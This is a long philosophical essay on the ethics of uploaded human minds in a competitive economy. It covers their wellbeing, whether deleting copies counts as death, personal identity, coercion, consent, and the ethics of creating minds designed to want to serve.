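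Asking uploads how they felt at random moments of the working day would be better evidence than asking whether they wanted to live. Asking them about their lives as a whole could mislead. Alexander describes an upload that takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and would presumably call it wonderful, even though a thousand copies work a full day for every day the original spends on holiday.

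### Would the most efficient work be enjoyable?

Competition could produce happy workers if happiness makes people work better. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom considers it unclear whether emulated brains would be happy working all the time.

How humans feel now, both in general and about their jobs, is some evidence of how uploads would feel. Some psychologists think that people's mood is mildly positive when nothing much is happening, perhaps because this encouraged our ancestors to explore. If they are right, an upload might feel fairly good by default on an ordinary working day. Feelings about work vary more, from boredom to absorption. Employers would mostly copy people who are absorbed in their work, so uploads should enjoy their jobs more than the average human does. However, hard work is an imperfect sign of enjoyment, since anxious perfectionists also work long hours.

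Uploads would also lack some present sources of unhappiness, such as injuries. Brains evolved to feel pain from hunger but not from a shortage of processing power, so being poor might feel less bad to an upload than to a hungry human, unless the upload's employer chose to make it feel worse.

Bostrom also considers whether happiness helped our ancestors to survive, and whether it would help uploads to compete. A woman who wins a promotion may be delighted for a month and then start to want the next one. If her discontent keeps her working, competition might favour uploads that always feel slightly behind. But if good moods make people more inventive and persistent, competition would favour cheerful uploads. The answer may depend on the job, since worry might help an auditor catch errors but keep a designer from trying anything new. Today's offices provide some hope, since making miserable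 employees a little happier does not usually seem to make them less productive.

How much enjoyment uploads could afford would depend on their wages. If a small edit made a keen worker happier but reduced its output by 2 percent, it could not survive the change on a wage 1 percent above its running costs, but could easily afford it on a wage 50 percent above them. According to Hanson's website, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware, a range that includes both of these wages and much higher ones.

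Alexander points out that uploads with switches to their own reward centres could feel good whatever they were doing, so they would not need leisure. A hedonist should welcome this if the switches produced liking, but not if they only produced wanting. On an objective-list theory, the pleasure would not make up for a life without freedom or knowledge.

Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is really happy to work eighteen hours a day, but he objects anyway. *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented society, also has little crime, ample food and full employment, and readers still find it horrifying because people value more than material security. Alexander calls his own values provincial and arbitrary but still wants to defend them.

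Hanson argues that critics should first look at the upload era as its residents would, and find out what they enjoy and take pride in. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares the critics to parents who want to disown a son for refusing to fight in a war. He says such parents should ask whether patriotism is really one of their deepest values or only an opinion they picked up. This is good advice for anyone who recoils from the scenario because it is strange. But an upload's pride in its work is weaker evidence than the son's convictions, because employers may have chosen to copy that upload because of its pride.

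### What poor and insecure humans report

Surveys of living people can test part of Hanson's claim about poverty. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) warns against romanticizing life on very little. According to survey data, poor people themselves do not see it that way. In international polls, people in rich countries generally report being more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones.

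Those polls usually miss small communities that live largely outside the cash economy. In a 2024 study in *PNAS*, Eric Galbraith and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people from Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Only 64 percent of the households had any cash income. People rated their satisfaction with life at an average of 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The lowest site average was 5.1, and four sites averaged above 8, which is as high as in Scandinavia. The question may not mean the same thing in every language, and the survey did not establish why some communities were so satisfied. But it does show that people with almost no money can report being very satisfied with their lives.

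This supports Hanson up to a point. But many people in these communities grow, catch or gather much of what they need, and they don't have to pay for each hour of thought. The keen worker would be more comfortable than they are, but it would have to keep paying to exist, and a single missed payment could stop it from running.

Outsiders may overestimate how bad a life of competitive work would be for an upload. When people imagine another life, they concentrate on what is different about it and forget how much the person living it will get used to. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking observed, for example, that Taylor Swift's morning coffee probably tastes much the same as anyone else's. Similarly, an upload that is keen on its work might hardly notice after a month that its office is virtual.

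A threat that never goes away may be harder to get used to. In 2002, Magnus Sverke and two colleagues combined 72 studies of job insecurity. Workers who felt less secure tended to have worse mental health (a correlation of −0.24) and slightly worse physical health (−0.16). Both links are modest, since 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. Many such studies question people only once, and anxious people may be quicker to think their jobs are at risk.

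Marianna Virtanen and colleagues reduced this problem in 2013 by combining 13 studies that followed about 174,000 people for an average of almost ten years. After adjusting for age, they found that people who felt insecure in their jobs were 32 percent more likely to develop coronary heart disease. The figure fell to 19 percent when they also adjusted for social background and other risk factors.

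Uploads have no coronary arteries, so the heart disease would not carry over, but the worry would, because it arises in the brain and a faithful emulation would reproduce it. The stakes would also be higher, since an upload that lost its job could lose its life too, unlike a clerk. On this evidence, insecurity would probably harm a keen worker more than low pay would.

Worry might also make deletion more likely. Chicago Booth Review's *Does Poverty Make You Behave Differently?* compares the stress that a hard financial problem causes a poor person to the loss of a full night's sleep, although it adds that scarcity can make people better at judging some trade-offs. An upload that worried about its output might produce less, which would give it more to worry about. Its employer could prevent this by restarting it each day from a state saved when it was calm, but the upload would then forget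 everything it had learned since.

Uploads would also know exactly how well they were doing. A passage from Hanson's book, quoted in Goodreads' *The Age of Em Quotes*, compares them to chess players, whose ratings prevent them from pretending to be better than they are and tend to make them less happy. The keen worker could look up how long other copies with the same performance figures had lasted. It would be frightening to find that most were gone within a year, but if they had typically worked for another fifty years, the worker could stop worrying for a while.

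Savings could make the threat of deletion much less severe by letting an upload retire at a slow speed. Alexander describes an upload that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has $10 in the bank. At 1 percent interest, its savings would pay to run it indefinitely at a thousandth of normal speed, though it would experience only about a week every twenty years. Saving the $10 would take ten years if the upload's wage were 1 percent above its running costs, and about ten weeks if it were 50 percent above them.

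## Is deleting an upload as bad as killing a human?

If an employer deletes the keen worker, it ends a mind that wanted to go on living. Doing that to a human would be killing. Unlike a human victim, though, the worker may leave behind other running copies of the same accountant and a backup saved that morning. How much this matters depends on why death is bad for the one who dies and on what survival requires.

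### Why death is bad for the one who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm anyone, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. If he was right, neither painlessly deleting an upload nor painlessly killing a human would harm the victim.

The usual reply is the deprivation account, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in a 1970 essay. Death harms people because it deprives them of the good things they would otherwise have had, even if they never notice the loss. A woman who dies in her sleep at thirty, with fifty good years ahead of her, loses far more than a woman who dies at ninety with one.

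For an upload, the years that matter are subjective. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would live forty years in about fifteen days. If its owner deleted it at the start of those fifteen days, it would lose all forty years. It would lose no life if its owner paused it for fifteen days and then restarted it.

Poverty could reduce what an upload loses by being deleted. On the deprivation account, an upload with nothing but misery ahead of it would lose little or nothing, and one about to run out of money would lose only the time it could still afford. But an employer can't make a deletion harmless by scheduling it. If a company plans to delete a worker at two o'clock and does it at one, it has deprived the worker of more than an hour of life, because it also set the two o'clock deadline.

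Jeff McMahan thinks that the length and quality of the lost future are not enough to explain the harm of death. In his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, he imagines a twenty-year-old whose disease will be fatal within five years. A treatment would let the patient live to about eighty, but it would erase all their memories and completely change their personality. On the deprivation account, the patient should clearly take the treatment, since sixty years is more than five. Yet many people would hesitate or refuse, because they would have so little psychological connection to whoever lived those sixty years.

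McMahan concludes that the harm of death also depends on the psychological ties between a person now and their future self, including memories, plans and character. One way to measure this harm is to multiply the value of each future year by the strength of the ties to it, from 0 to 1, and add up the results. If someone has forty good years ahead, each worth 1 point, the loss is 40 on the deprivation account. If the ties fade steadily from 1 to 0.5 over those years, the weighted loss is 30.

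A faithful upload of Ana would have the same ties to its future as she has to hers. If both had the same number of years ahead, the upload would lose 30 years by being deleted, as Ana would by being killed. The planless worker, which lives from one task to the next, would lose much less by being deleted, although its pain counts as much as Ana's.

How much a victim loses is also different from how badly the killer wrongs them. A man who murders a ninety-year-old takes less from her than he would from a student, but on the usual view the murder is just as wrong. If an upload has full moral status, deleting it against its will could be as wrong as murder even if it had only a week left to run on its hardware.

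### Would a copy be the same person?

Two copies of Ana's upload would be identical, like two prints of a photograph, but they could not be the same being, according to a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute. If each copy were the same being as the original, the copies would also be the same being as each other, and one could not die while the other carried on. The post compares copying to the splitting of an embryo into identical twins, which happens in about 1 in 200 early embryos. The twins start out alike, but they are two individuals, and neither is the embryo they came from.

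Some philosophers think that a person is a living animal and survives only as long as the animal does. On this view, Ana would not survive a scan that destroyed her brain, so deleting an upload could not kill her. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, examines several possibilities for what the upload itself is, including an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, and a pattern. The answer matters for deletion because an upload that is a pattern could survive a move to another server, while the move would end one that is a particular machine, however carefully the operator transferred the file.

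Others think that people survive through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, asks readers to imagine being mortally wounded in a car crash. Doctors offer either a dangerous transplant of their brain or an upload of their mind to a supercomputer that would control a new body. The upload would preserve their psychology without the original brain, and Taveira argues that a person could survive it. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, goes further and calls brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death".

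Copying is awkward for this view because both copies are equally continuous with the original. One response is that the original survives only if it has a single successor. Whether Ana's upload lives or dies would then depend on whether a technician in another building had started a second copy. Michael Cerullo, quoted in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, instead thinks we have to accept that "personal identity can branch into multiple copies", each continuous with the original.

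The philosopher Derek Parfit thought we should care about Relation R rather than identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and a person can have that relation to more than one future self. Suppose surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him. But if only one half had worked, the man would have counted that as survival, and it is hard to see how a second success could turn it into death. According to Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, many people who have thought about the question agree with Parfit.

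One could also treat every copy as a new person from the moment it starts running. It begins with all of Ana's memories, but its experiences after that are its own.

Most philosophers do not think that a human would survive uploading. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered a question in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54.2 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, 27.5 percent chose survival and 18.4 percent gave some other answer. This is surprising at first, because far more respondents favoured a psychological view of personal identity (43.7 percent) than a biological one (19.1 percent). Some of those who favour the psychological view may doubt that an upload would have a mind to continue. In answer to another question, only 39.2 percent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. The survey's response rate was low,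 at 23 percent of the philosophers in its target group.

These figures concern what happens to the human. A philosopher who thinks Ana dies on the scanning table can still think the upload is a new person with a life of its own to lose.

### One copy, one hour or forty years

Suppose Ana's upload has a meeting to attend and accounts to check. At 09:00 its operator makes a copy to check the accounts. At 13:00 the operator saves a backup of the copy, and at 14:00 ends the copy without saving again. The copy could have lived another forty years if it had been given hardware to run on. All these times are subjective.

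If the operator later runs the backup, the accountant that wakes up has lost one hour and may have to find an error in the March invoices again.

If nobody runs the backup, the loss depends on who the copy was. On the branching view, the person who was checking accounts is also the person in the meeting, so that person is still alive and has lost only the five hours since nine o'clock. Parfit's approach gives roughly the same answer without claiming that the two are one person, because the upload in the meeting has the copy's memories, plans and love for Ana's daughter, and lacks only the memory of what the copy did that day.

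If the copy was a separate person, it has lost forty years of life. The original may live another forty years, but that doesn't help the copy, just as a twin's survival doesn't help the twin who died. Running the backup would help the copy only if a person can continue from a saved file. Someone who thinks a mind lasts only as long as a single unbroken run will regard the restored accountant as another new person.

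| View of the copy | Loss if nobody runs the backup | Loss if someone runs it |
|---|---|---|
| People are animals | None to Ana; the copy's own loss depends on what it is | None to Ana; the copy's own loss depends on what it is |
| One person in two branches | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Parfit: psychological ties are what matter | About 5 hours | About 1 hour |
| A separate person who can continue from a file | 40 years | 1 hour |
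| A separate person who exists only in this run | 40 years | 40 years |

The five-hour figures assume that the original keeps running. If the operator also ends the original, and nobody runs a backup of either, the loss is decades even on the branching view.

Forty years is about 70,000 times as long as five hours, so even a small doubt about identity matters a great deal. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the copy was only a branch of the original should still allow a 1 percent chance that it lost forty years, which is an expected loss of nearly five months per copy. A company that ended a hundred copies a day, relying on one theory of identity, would be taking a considerable risk with other people's lives.

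On Parfit's view, the loss from deleting a copy also grows with time. After one morning, the original would still carry on nearly everything the copy cared about. After ten years in a different trade, with a different husband, the copy would have plans and attachments that nobody else shared, so deleting it would be a far greater loss. The change is gradual, and there is no exact point at which deletion stops amounting to forgetting and becomes death.

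The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, that both "death" and "same person" will be matters of degree for conscious robots that can be restored from backups. He imagines one called Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later. Her backup is five months old, so she has to retake her knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, her friends would have more to mourn, and if it came from when she was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death.

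### A backup that nobody runs

A backup is a file that has no experiences and gives an upload no more life until someone pays for hardware and runs it. If the deleted copy is a separate person who can continue from a file, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will run the backup, the expected loss is still about twenty years. If the chance is zero, the copy loses as much as it would without a backup.

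Saving copies of an upload would probably be easier than ensuring that somebody restarts it. According to an estimate on the website for Hanson's book, uploads could afford to store a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. An upload that did this would rarely lose more than a few minutes of memories in an accident, as long as somebody then restarted it.

If an accident destroys an upload that works well, someone usually has a reason to restart it from a backup. But if an upload loses its job because it is too slow, its backup is too slow as well, and no investor will want to run it, though a friend or a charity might. So under competition, backups would protect uploads much better against hardware failures than against obsolescence.

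Sandberg raised related questions with Live Science, asking whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property and what should happen to inactive backups. The answers could decide whether some uploads ever run again, because a backup that didn't own enough to pay for its own hardware would have to wait for a benefactor.

Destroying a backup can wrong someone even if she never needs it. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Dr. Evil secretly deletes Shriya's backup, and nobody notices. He has wronged her by putting her at risk, but it is hard to say how serious the wrong is. Schwitzgebel wonders whether the deletion is more like assault or reckless endangerment.

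Backups could also make other people less careful. Schwitzgebel asks whom firefighters should save if they can rescue either two humans or Shriya and her housemate, who both have backups from seven months ago. The humans seem to have the stronger claim because they would lose everything. But if rescuers always reason this way, irreplaceable people become privileged, and artificial people never have fully equal rights. The case for saving the humans first also assumes that someone will run the backups. If no one would, the uploads have as much to lose as the humans.

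### Is the end of a spur like a forgotten evening?

Hanson expects that uploads would not regard the end of a spur as death. According to his book's website, they would see the spur "as a part of them they choose not to remember". Shulman, who traces the comparison to Hanson's 1994 essay, writes that if psychological similarity is what matters, replacing an upload with a copy from the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking.

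Another of Parfit's examples fits a spur even better. Some sleeping pills leave people awake for a while but erase their memory of the last part of the evening. Suppose a man took one nearly an hour ago and is now reading in bed. Whoever wakes up tomorrow will remember nothing of this half-hour, so the man is on a branch that is about to end. Few people would be frightened by this. A spur in its last half-hour is in much the same position, except that the person who will carry on is already awake somewhere else.

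For many people that exception is decisive. The man in bed expects to wake up because the brain that is following the story will still be there in the morning, whereas the spur's own run will stop. If the man learned that a gunman would shoot him at midnight, it would hardly comfort him that a perfect duplicate in the next room remembered everything up to half past eleven.

Parfit would say the fear is natural but mistaken, because what is worth caring about continues in the duplicate. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person would say the fear is correct. More examples are unlikely to settle this, since the two sides can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about which facts matter.

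The comparison is also more convincing before copying than after. At one minute to nine, Ana's upload can look forward to both the meeting and the accounts, and may not mind that one branch will end after lunch. At one minute to two, the copy knows that it is the branch about to end. Reason magazine makes this objection to Hanson, who doesn't expect spurs to resist their ending. It argues that each spur would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity, which creates a huge potential source of conflict.

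A spur that accepts deletion willingly might still lose its life. Shulman points out that uploads could accept deletion for different reasons. Some would believe they survive in their other copies. Others would expect to die but accept it for something they value, as a soldier might die for her country. The soldier understands death, and her courage doesn't make it a small loss. Whether her agreement would justify sending her is a separate question.

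Shulman also explains why employers would want so many spurs. People do their best work only during the part of the day when they are rested and interested. An operator could save an upload at its best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

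In his paper on the ethics of emulation, Sandberg noticed that if ending a running copy is wrong in itself, someone could commit thousands of wrongs in an afternoon by repeatedly starting and deleting the same file, even if the runs were identical and none was unpleasant. Someone who finds this absurd may say that deletion matters only when something new is lost, such as a morning's thoughts. But then an upload with an identical copy running in sync could be deleted without losing anything that matters. Whether that is right depends on whether identical lives count more than once.

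The alternative to ending spurs is to let them retire. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* discusses the worry that a temporary copy who helps a permanent one and then retires is treated unfairly. Retirement would be better for the copy than deletion, but the cost would grow each year. At $88 a year for each spur running at a thousandth of normal speed, an upload that made one spur on each of 300 working days would add $26,400 to its yearly bills, and another $26,400 the next year.

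### When every copy goes at once

The comparisons that make deleting an upload seem less bad than killing a human all assume that someone survives to carry on. Competition would often eliminate that survivor too, because copies with the same skills become obsolete at the same time.

Shulman described such a case in 2008, in an online debate with Hanson. Millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, live on a Google server farm and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work more cheaply. Google will soon evict the Alices. Shulman calls this the genocide of a close-knit group and asks whether they would accept it peacefully. They might use politics or violence to get the money to keep running, and could find allies among other uploads who expected the same treatment.

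On the branching view, a single copy of Alice that starts at nine and ends after lunch loses only those few hours. If every copy ends, no Alice is left to remember anything, and this is a death on the branching view as it is on the others. It might even count as one very large death rather than millions, though that seems a strange way to describe it. Old backups of Alice would help only if someone had a use for a programmer who knew only the obsolete programming language.

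Hanson replied in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that human cultures have adapted to terrible things before, including genocide, and that uploads would probably adapt too. He also noted that farming once seemed repugnant to hunters, and industry to farmers, but the groups that adopted them won. This is a reasonable answer to Shulman's doubt that such a society could last, but adapting to the deaths wouldn't make them any less bad. Parents in many past societies expected to bury several of their children, and that expectation didn't reduce what the children lost by dying.

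### Living under the threat

The threat of deletion can do harm even if nobody carries it out. An employer who never deleted anyone could still keep a worker frightened for forty years. The worker's fear would depend on what it believed about deletion. A spur that thought of its end as forgetting would have little to fear from a threat to end it an hour early, but one that thought it was a separate person might be terrified. Its terror would be just as unpleasant if its theory of identity was wrong.

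Backups could make threats more effective. A human can be killed only once, but an employer could threaten an upload, see how it responded, restore it from a backup made before the threat, and try a different threat. The upload would never know how many times this had happened.

Whether such a threat is coercion depends on what the upload is entitled to. "Work faster or I'll delete you" sounds like a threat, but an employer who owned the hardware could call it an offer of more running time in return for more work. Philosophers usually separate threats from offers by asking whether refusing would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be. By that test, the employer is coercing the upload if it has a right to keep running, and is otherwise only driving a hard bargain. A reader of Overcoming Bias dismissed the distinction and thought that workers in this position have no choice, just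 as in official slavery.

Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, think that people can be unfree even when nobody threatens them. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him, and he has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination. An upload's operator could pause, copy, edit or delete it at will. A spur would be especially helpless because, as Reason points out, it would have only the energy and computing time that its task required, and so little chance to work out how to avoid erasure. This domination would still be objectionable even if only five hours were lost when a spur ended, because the same operator also decides what happens to the original.

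### Cutting off an upload that cannot pay

Many people think that killing is worse than letting someone die. They would blame a man who poisons a beggar more than one who walks past a starving beggar. If turning off an upload that has stopped paying its host is only letting it die, the host might seem much less guilty than a killer.

A similar problem arises when someone turns off a patient's ventilator. If a doctor does it at the patient's request, most people say that he lets her die. If her enemy sneaks in and flips the same switch, he kills her. In a 1993 article, McMahan explained the difference partly by who was providing the aid and whether that person had to keep contributing for it to continue. The doctor withdraws his own aid, while the enemy cuts off aid that someone else is providing.

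By this test, a company that stops supplying power to an upload with unpaid bills probably lets it die. A hacker who shuts down an upload that has paid for the month kills it, and so does a creditor who seizes a machine that the upload owns and is running on. A company that breaks its contract to host an upload in order to make room for a better customer seems more like the hacker.

Erasing the upload's file is harder to excuse, because the company only has to pause the upload to free the hardware. Someone might later pay to run it, and storing the file should cost very little compared with running a mind. If the company also deletes the file, it withdraws its own help and prevents anyone else from helping, as the doctor would if he turned off the ventilator and then locked the door against another hospital's ambulance.

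Letting die can also be as bad as killing. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and the man watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first, although he did nothing. Parents who stop feeding a baby can't defend themselves by saying they only withdrew aid, because they had a duty to provide it. A company that makes a thousand copies of Ana, knowing most will be unable to pay within a year, is closer to those parents than to a passer-by.

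An employer who dismisses a human clerk takes away her income, and in a country without welfare she might eventually starve. But she still has a working body, and she may have weeks before she runs out of food, during which she can look for work, borrow from her sister or beg. An upload's employer might own the machine that runs its whole mind, so the upload could lose its job and its life in the same second.

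If a different company hosted the upload, dismissal would be more like the human case. An upload with $240 in savings and a running cost of $10 an hour would have a day to find another job. It could also slow down to a thousandth of its normal speed, which would make the $240 last about a thousand days. It would still experience only one day, but its friends would have more time to raise money.

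## Does consent, or being selected to like the work, make the treatment permissible?

An employer who works the keen worker for seventy-two hours a week and deletes it when it slows down might say that the worker agreed to this. Ana may have signed a contract before the company copied her, or the worker may say yes when its manager asks. The company may also have chosen Ana from thousands of candidates because her copies would enjoy the job and approve of the terms. Agreement can make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong, as when a patient consents to surgery. But the right person has to agree under the right conditions, and both are hard to arrange with uploads.

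### What Ana can sign for her copy

Suppose Ana signs a contract that commits any copy of her to forty years of accounting work at whatever wage the market sets, followed by deletion. The copy wakes up remembering that it signed, but after a week it wants to leave.

If the copy is a separate person, it never signed anything. Ana did, and she can't commit the copy to forty years of work any more than she can commit her sister. The copy remembers signing, but that is a memory of what Ana did, so it doesn't show that the copy consented.

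If the copy is Ana herself in a second branch, she has bound only herself, and the company has a better case. But it still has to answer John Stuart Mill's objection to voluntary slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended people's freedom to make bad choices, but he would not let them sell themselves into slavery. He argued that we respect a man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all his later liberty. The principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a free society would allow such a sale. But his seller disposes only of his own life, so Nozick's view would help the company only if Ana and the copy are one person.

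Mill also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's opinion that contracts for personal service should bind people only for a limited time. For an upload, the limit would have to be set in subjective time, since a fast upload could experience centuries of work in one calendar year.

Courts have faced a similar problem with debt. In 1908 an Alabama farmhand called Alonzo Bailey left a year's contract after little more than a month, without repaying a $15 advance. State law treated this as evidence of fraud, and a court sentenced him to hard labour. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1911 because it used criminal punishment to make people work off debts. Bailey still owed the money, but the state could not force him to finish the year's work. In Hanson's 1994 example, a lawyer's copy might start life owing money for its own hardware. That copy would be in Bailey's position, except that its creditor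 could switch it off.

Ana's consent still matters, because copying her without it would wrong her, however it affected the copy. Her consent may also carry more weight than a parent's decision about a child, at least if she expects to wake up as the copy. Three firefighters who draw straws for a dangerous job accept the same risk, so the loser can't complain about the draw. But if he loses his nerve at the door, the others may not force him into the building. Similarly, a spur that agrees at nine to end at two, then changes its mind a minute before two, has broken its word. Its employer could fairly refuse to pay it for any more work. Deleting it would be much harder to justify, especially when saving its state would cost so little.

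### The people who would sign anything

Workers today get some protection from other people's refusals. If 9,999 miners in 10,000 turn down a mine's terrible terms, the mine stays nearly empty until the owner improves the offer. Uploads would lack this protection, because an employer could fill every post with copies of the one accountant in 10,000 who accepts.

A contributor to *Superintelligence 18* thought it would be easy to find people who would consent to being copied with minimal assurances, and quite possibly none, about what would happen to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who do not identify with their copies, and the contributor suspected that many such people are already alive. A law against running a copy without the original's consent would prevent theft, but it could still leave the whole labour market to copies whose originals cared least about what happened to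 them.

However, an egoist's copy would also be an egoist, and would care a great deal about the suffering it faced, even though the original did not care when he signed. The people most willing to sign would therefore have copies with the strongest motive to reject the contract. Employers would soon notice this and look for people whose copies would still accept the terms after waking up.

### Agreeing when refusal means deletion

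The company could cancel Ana's contract and ask the copy for consent instead. That consent is questionable because the company will delete the copy if it refuses, even though it would seem patronising to overrule a keen worker who is an intelligent adult and understands the job and the pay.

People can give valid consent even when the alternative is death. A patient with gangrene who agrees to an amputation gives valid consent, although she would die without it, but a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber does not. The surgeon didn't cause the gangrene, whereas the robber creates the danger in order to get the wallet. A company that copies an upload, gives the copy no savings, runs it on the company's hardware and then offers it work or deletion is closer to the robber, because the company arranged for the copy to need what the company sells. If an upload has run out of savings for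 some other reason, a different company that offers it work is closer to the surgeon.

Even then, the upload's agreement might not make the terms fair. In a 1903 English case, a ship was dragging its anchors in bad weather and drifting towards another vessel. The master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's captain accepted. The court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200. The captain's agreement made the tow permissible without making its price fair.

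Employers in Hanson's economy could reply that they have no £800 to give back, because rivals would undercut anyone who paid much more than the running cost. This is a reasonable defence for a single employer. But someone keeps making copies who will have no better option, and the copies' agreement to work can't justify making them, because they can agree only once they exist.

Copying also makes it easy to manufacture consent. Suppose the keen worker would agree to a seven-day week only 1 percent of the time, depending on its mood and the wording of the question. An employer could ask, restore the worker from a backup after each refusal, and ask again. The employer would have a 95 percent chance of getting a yes within 300 attempts, and could then start every later copy from the moment of agreement.

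A less obvious way to get consent is to choose the worker's state of mind. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that finds its emulated worker does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. Such a company would presumably ask for her consent while she is in that state.

The keen worker's consent would mean much more if the company first paid for a year of running time, whether or not the worker agreed, and disclosed every refusal it had erased.

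After ten years, the worker might agree without any pressure because, like the poor people Sen worried about, it has stopped wanting anything else. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The social theorist Jon Elster compared it to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox's opinion is a poor reason to keep grapes from him, since he might change his mind if he could reach them. Dismissing everything that poor people say about their own lives would be insulting, so a better response is to offer them a real alternative and ask again. If the worker still chose accounts after a month of guaranteed leisure, its employer could take the answer seriously.

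An employer can avoid this objection by choosing to copy people who already enjoy the work. Ana loved accounting before anyone thought of copying her, so nobody had to wear her down.

### Minds that want to serve

Philosophers have mostly debated this kind of approval in the case of robots. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) argues that people may build persons as intelligent as themselves who are designed to want to do work that humans find unpleasant. On his account, slaves work against their will, and a robot that finds clean laundry as rewarding as humans find an orgasm would not. A life of laundry would bore most humans, but the robot might be equally puzzled by our fondness for tea.

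Petersen compares the robot to a retriever, which loves to fetch because people bred it to. Letting the dog fetch doesn't wrong it, and he doesn't think this would obviously change if the dog became as clever as a person and still loved fetching.

Most people are repelled by engineering *humans* to be contented servants, and critics say that engineering robots this way is no different. Petersen finds the repulsion surprisingly hard to justify. Engineers who give a launderer's desires to someone who would have been a philosopher deprive that person of a better life. But a robot built from scratch has no other life to lose, and adding a happy launderer to the world does not obviously make the world worse.

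However, he thinks it is wrong to rewrite the desires of an existing person who would have objected. A robot that reasons itself out of its love of laundry may leave, and forcing it to stay would be slavery. He also thinks nobody may own it. Since people would have a strong incentive to believe that robot servants are permissible, he recommends a wide margin for error.

In 2019 the philosopher Bartek Chomanski argued that even if a servant is happy and autonomous, its makers are manipulative because they are too ready to decide how another person will live. In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…*, he argues that the wrongness of building such servants is not a sufficient reason to criminalise it.

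In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about AI that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators. They think an AI that deserves as much consideration as a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values its makers did not choose. Their example, which Bradley and Saad quote, is Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that feels ecstatic as it plunges into the sun and sends back data. It knows its makers gave it the desire to do this, and it is glad they did. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if its mission were trivial enough, its willingness to die would show a lack of self-respect, and building it would be wrong.

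Devotion can be harder to object to when nobody suffers from it. *Against Safety and Alignment* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) discusses Klara, an "Artificial Friend" designed to want nothing more than to serve the child assigned to her. Her existence makes nobody unhappy and several people happier, and Schwitzgebel grants that her devotion is beautiful from a certain perspective. Someone who objects to making Klara therefore has to argue that nobody should make a person for this purpose.

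Bales (2024) tries to explain why in *Against Willing Servitude*. He assumes, in the makers' favor, that the servants enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. He still thinks the makers would impair the servants' autonomy, by which he means their ability to govern themselves.

Bales's first concern is that all of these servants' desires depend on someone else's. They vacuum because a human wants a clean room and cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems not to recognise her own value, but even she must have some wishes of her own, which the servants lack.

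Bales also thinks it matters how someone acquired a desire. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is not, until a dean hypnotises Beth to make her psychologically like Ann. The two women now have much the same desires, but only Ann seems to be governing herself. On one account Bales discusses, a maker compels someone by implanting a desire that is practically impossible to shed. He prefers to say that the maker shows disrespect by making another person's will serve the maker's own wishes. He thinks this can be wrong even if that person would otherwise never have existed.

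### Do these arguments apply to copies of real people?

Petersen's defence covers only persons who have had their desires from the start. It would not support an employer who edits a running upload to make it love accounting, however delighted the upload was afterwards, because the upload would be in Beth's position. An employer who copies Ana because she already loves accounting does not rewrite anyone's desires. But neither employer would meet Petersen's other conditions if it owned its workers or refused to let them leave.

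Bales's worry about borrowed desires mostly doesn't apply to the keen worker, which likes accounting for the same reasons Ana does and also misses Ana's daughter. He allows that an AI could serve humans to some extent and still be autonomous if it had a broad range of desires and could give up many of them. Employers could make his objection apply by searching for people who live only to please their boss, and they might find the few they would need.

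It is harder to decide whether selection gives an upload its desires in an objectionable way. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, since that depends on how she learned. Similarly, the employer's choice explains why there are a million workers like the keen one and hardly any who would rather play the piano, but the keen worker loves accounts because of Ana's life.

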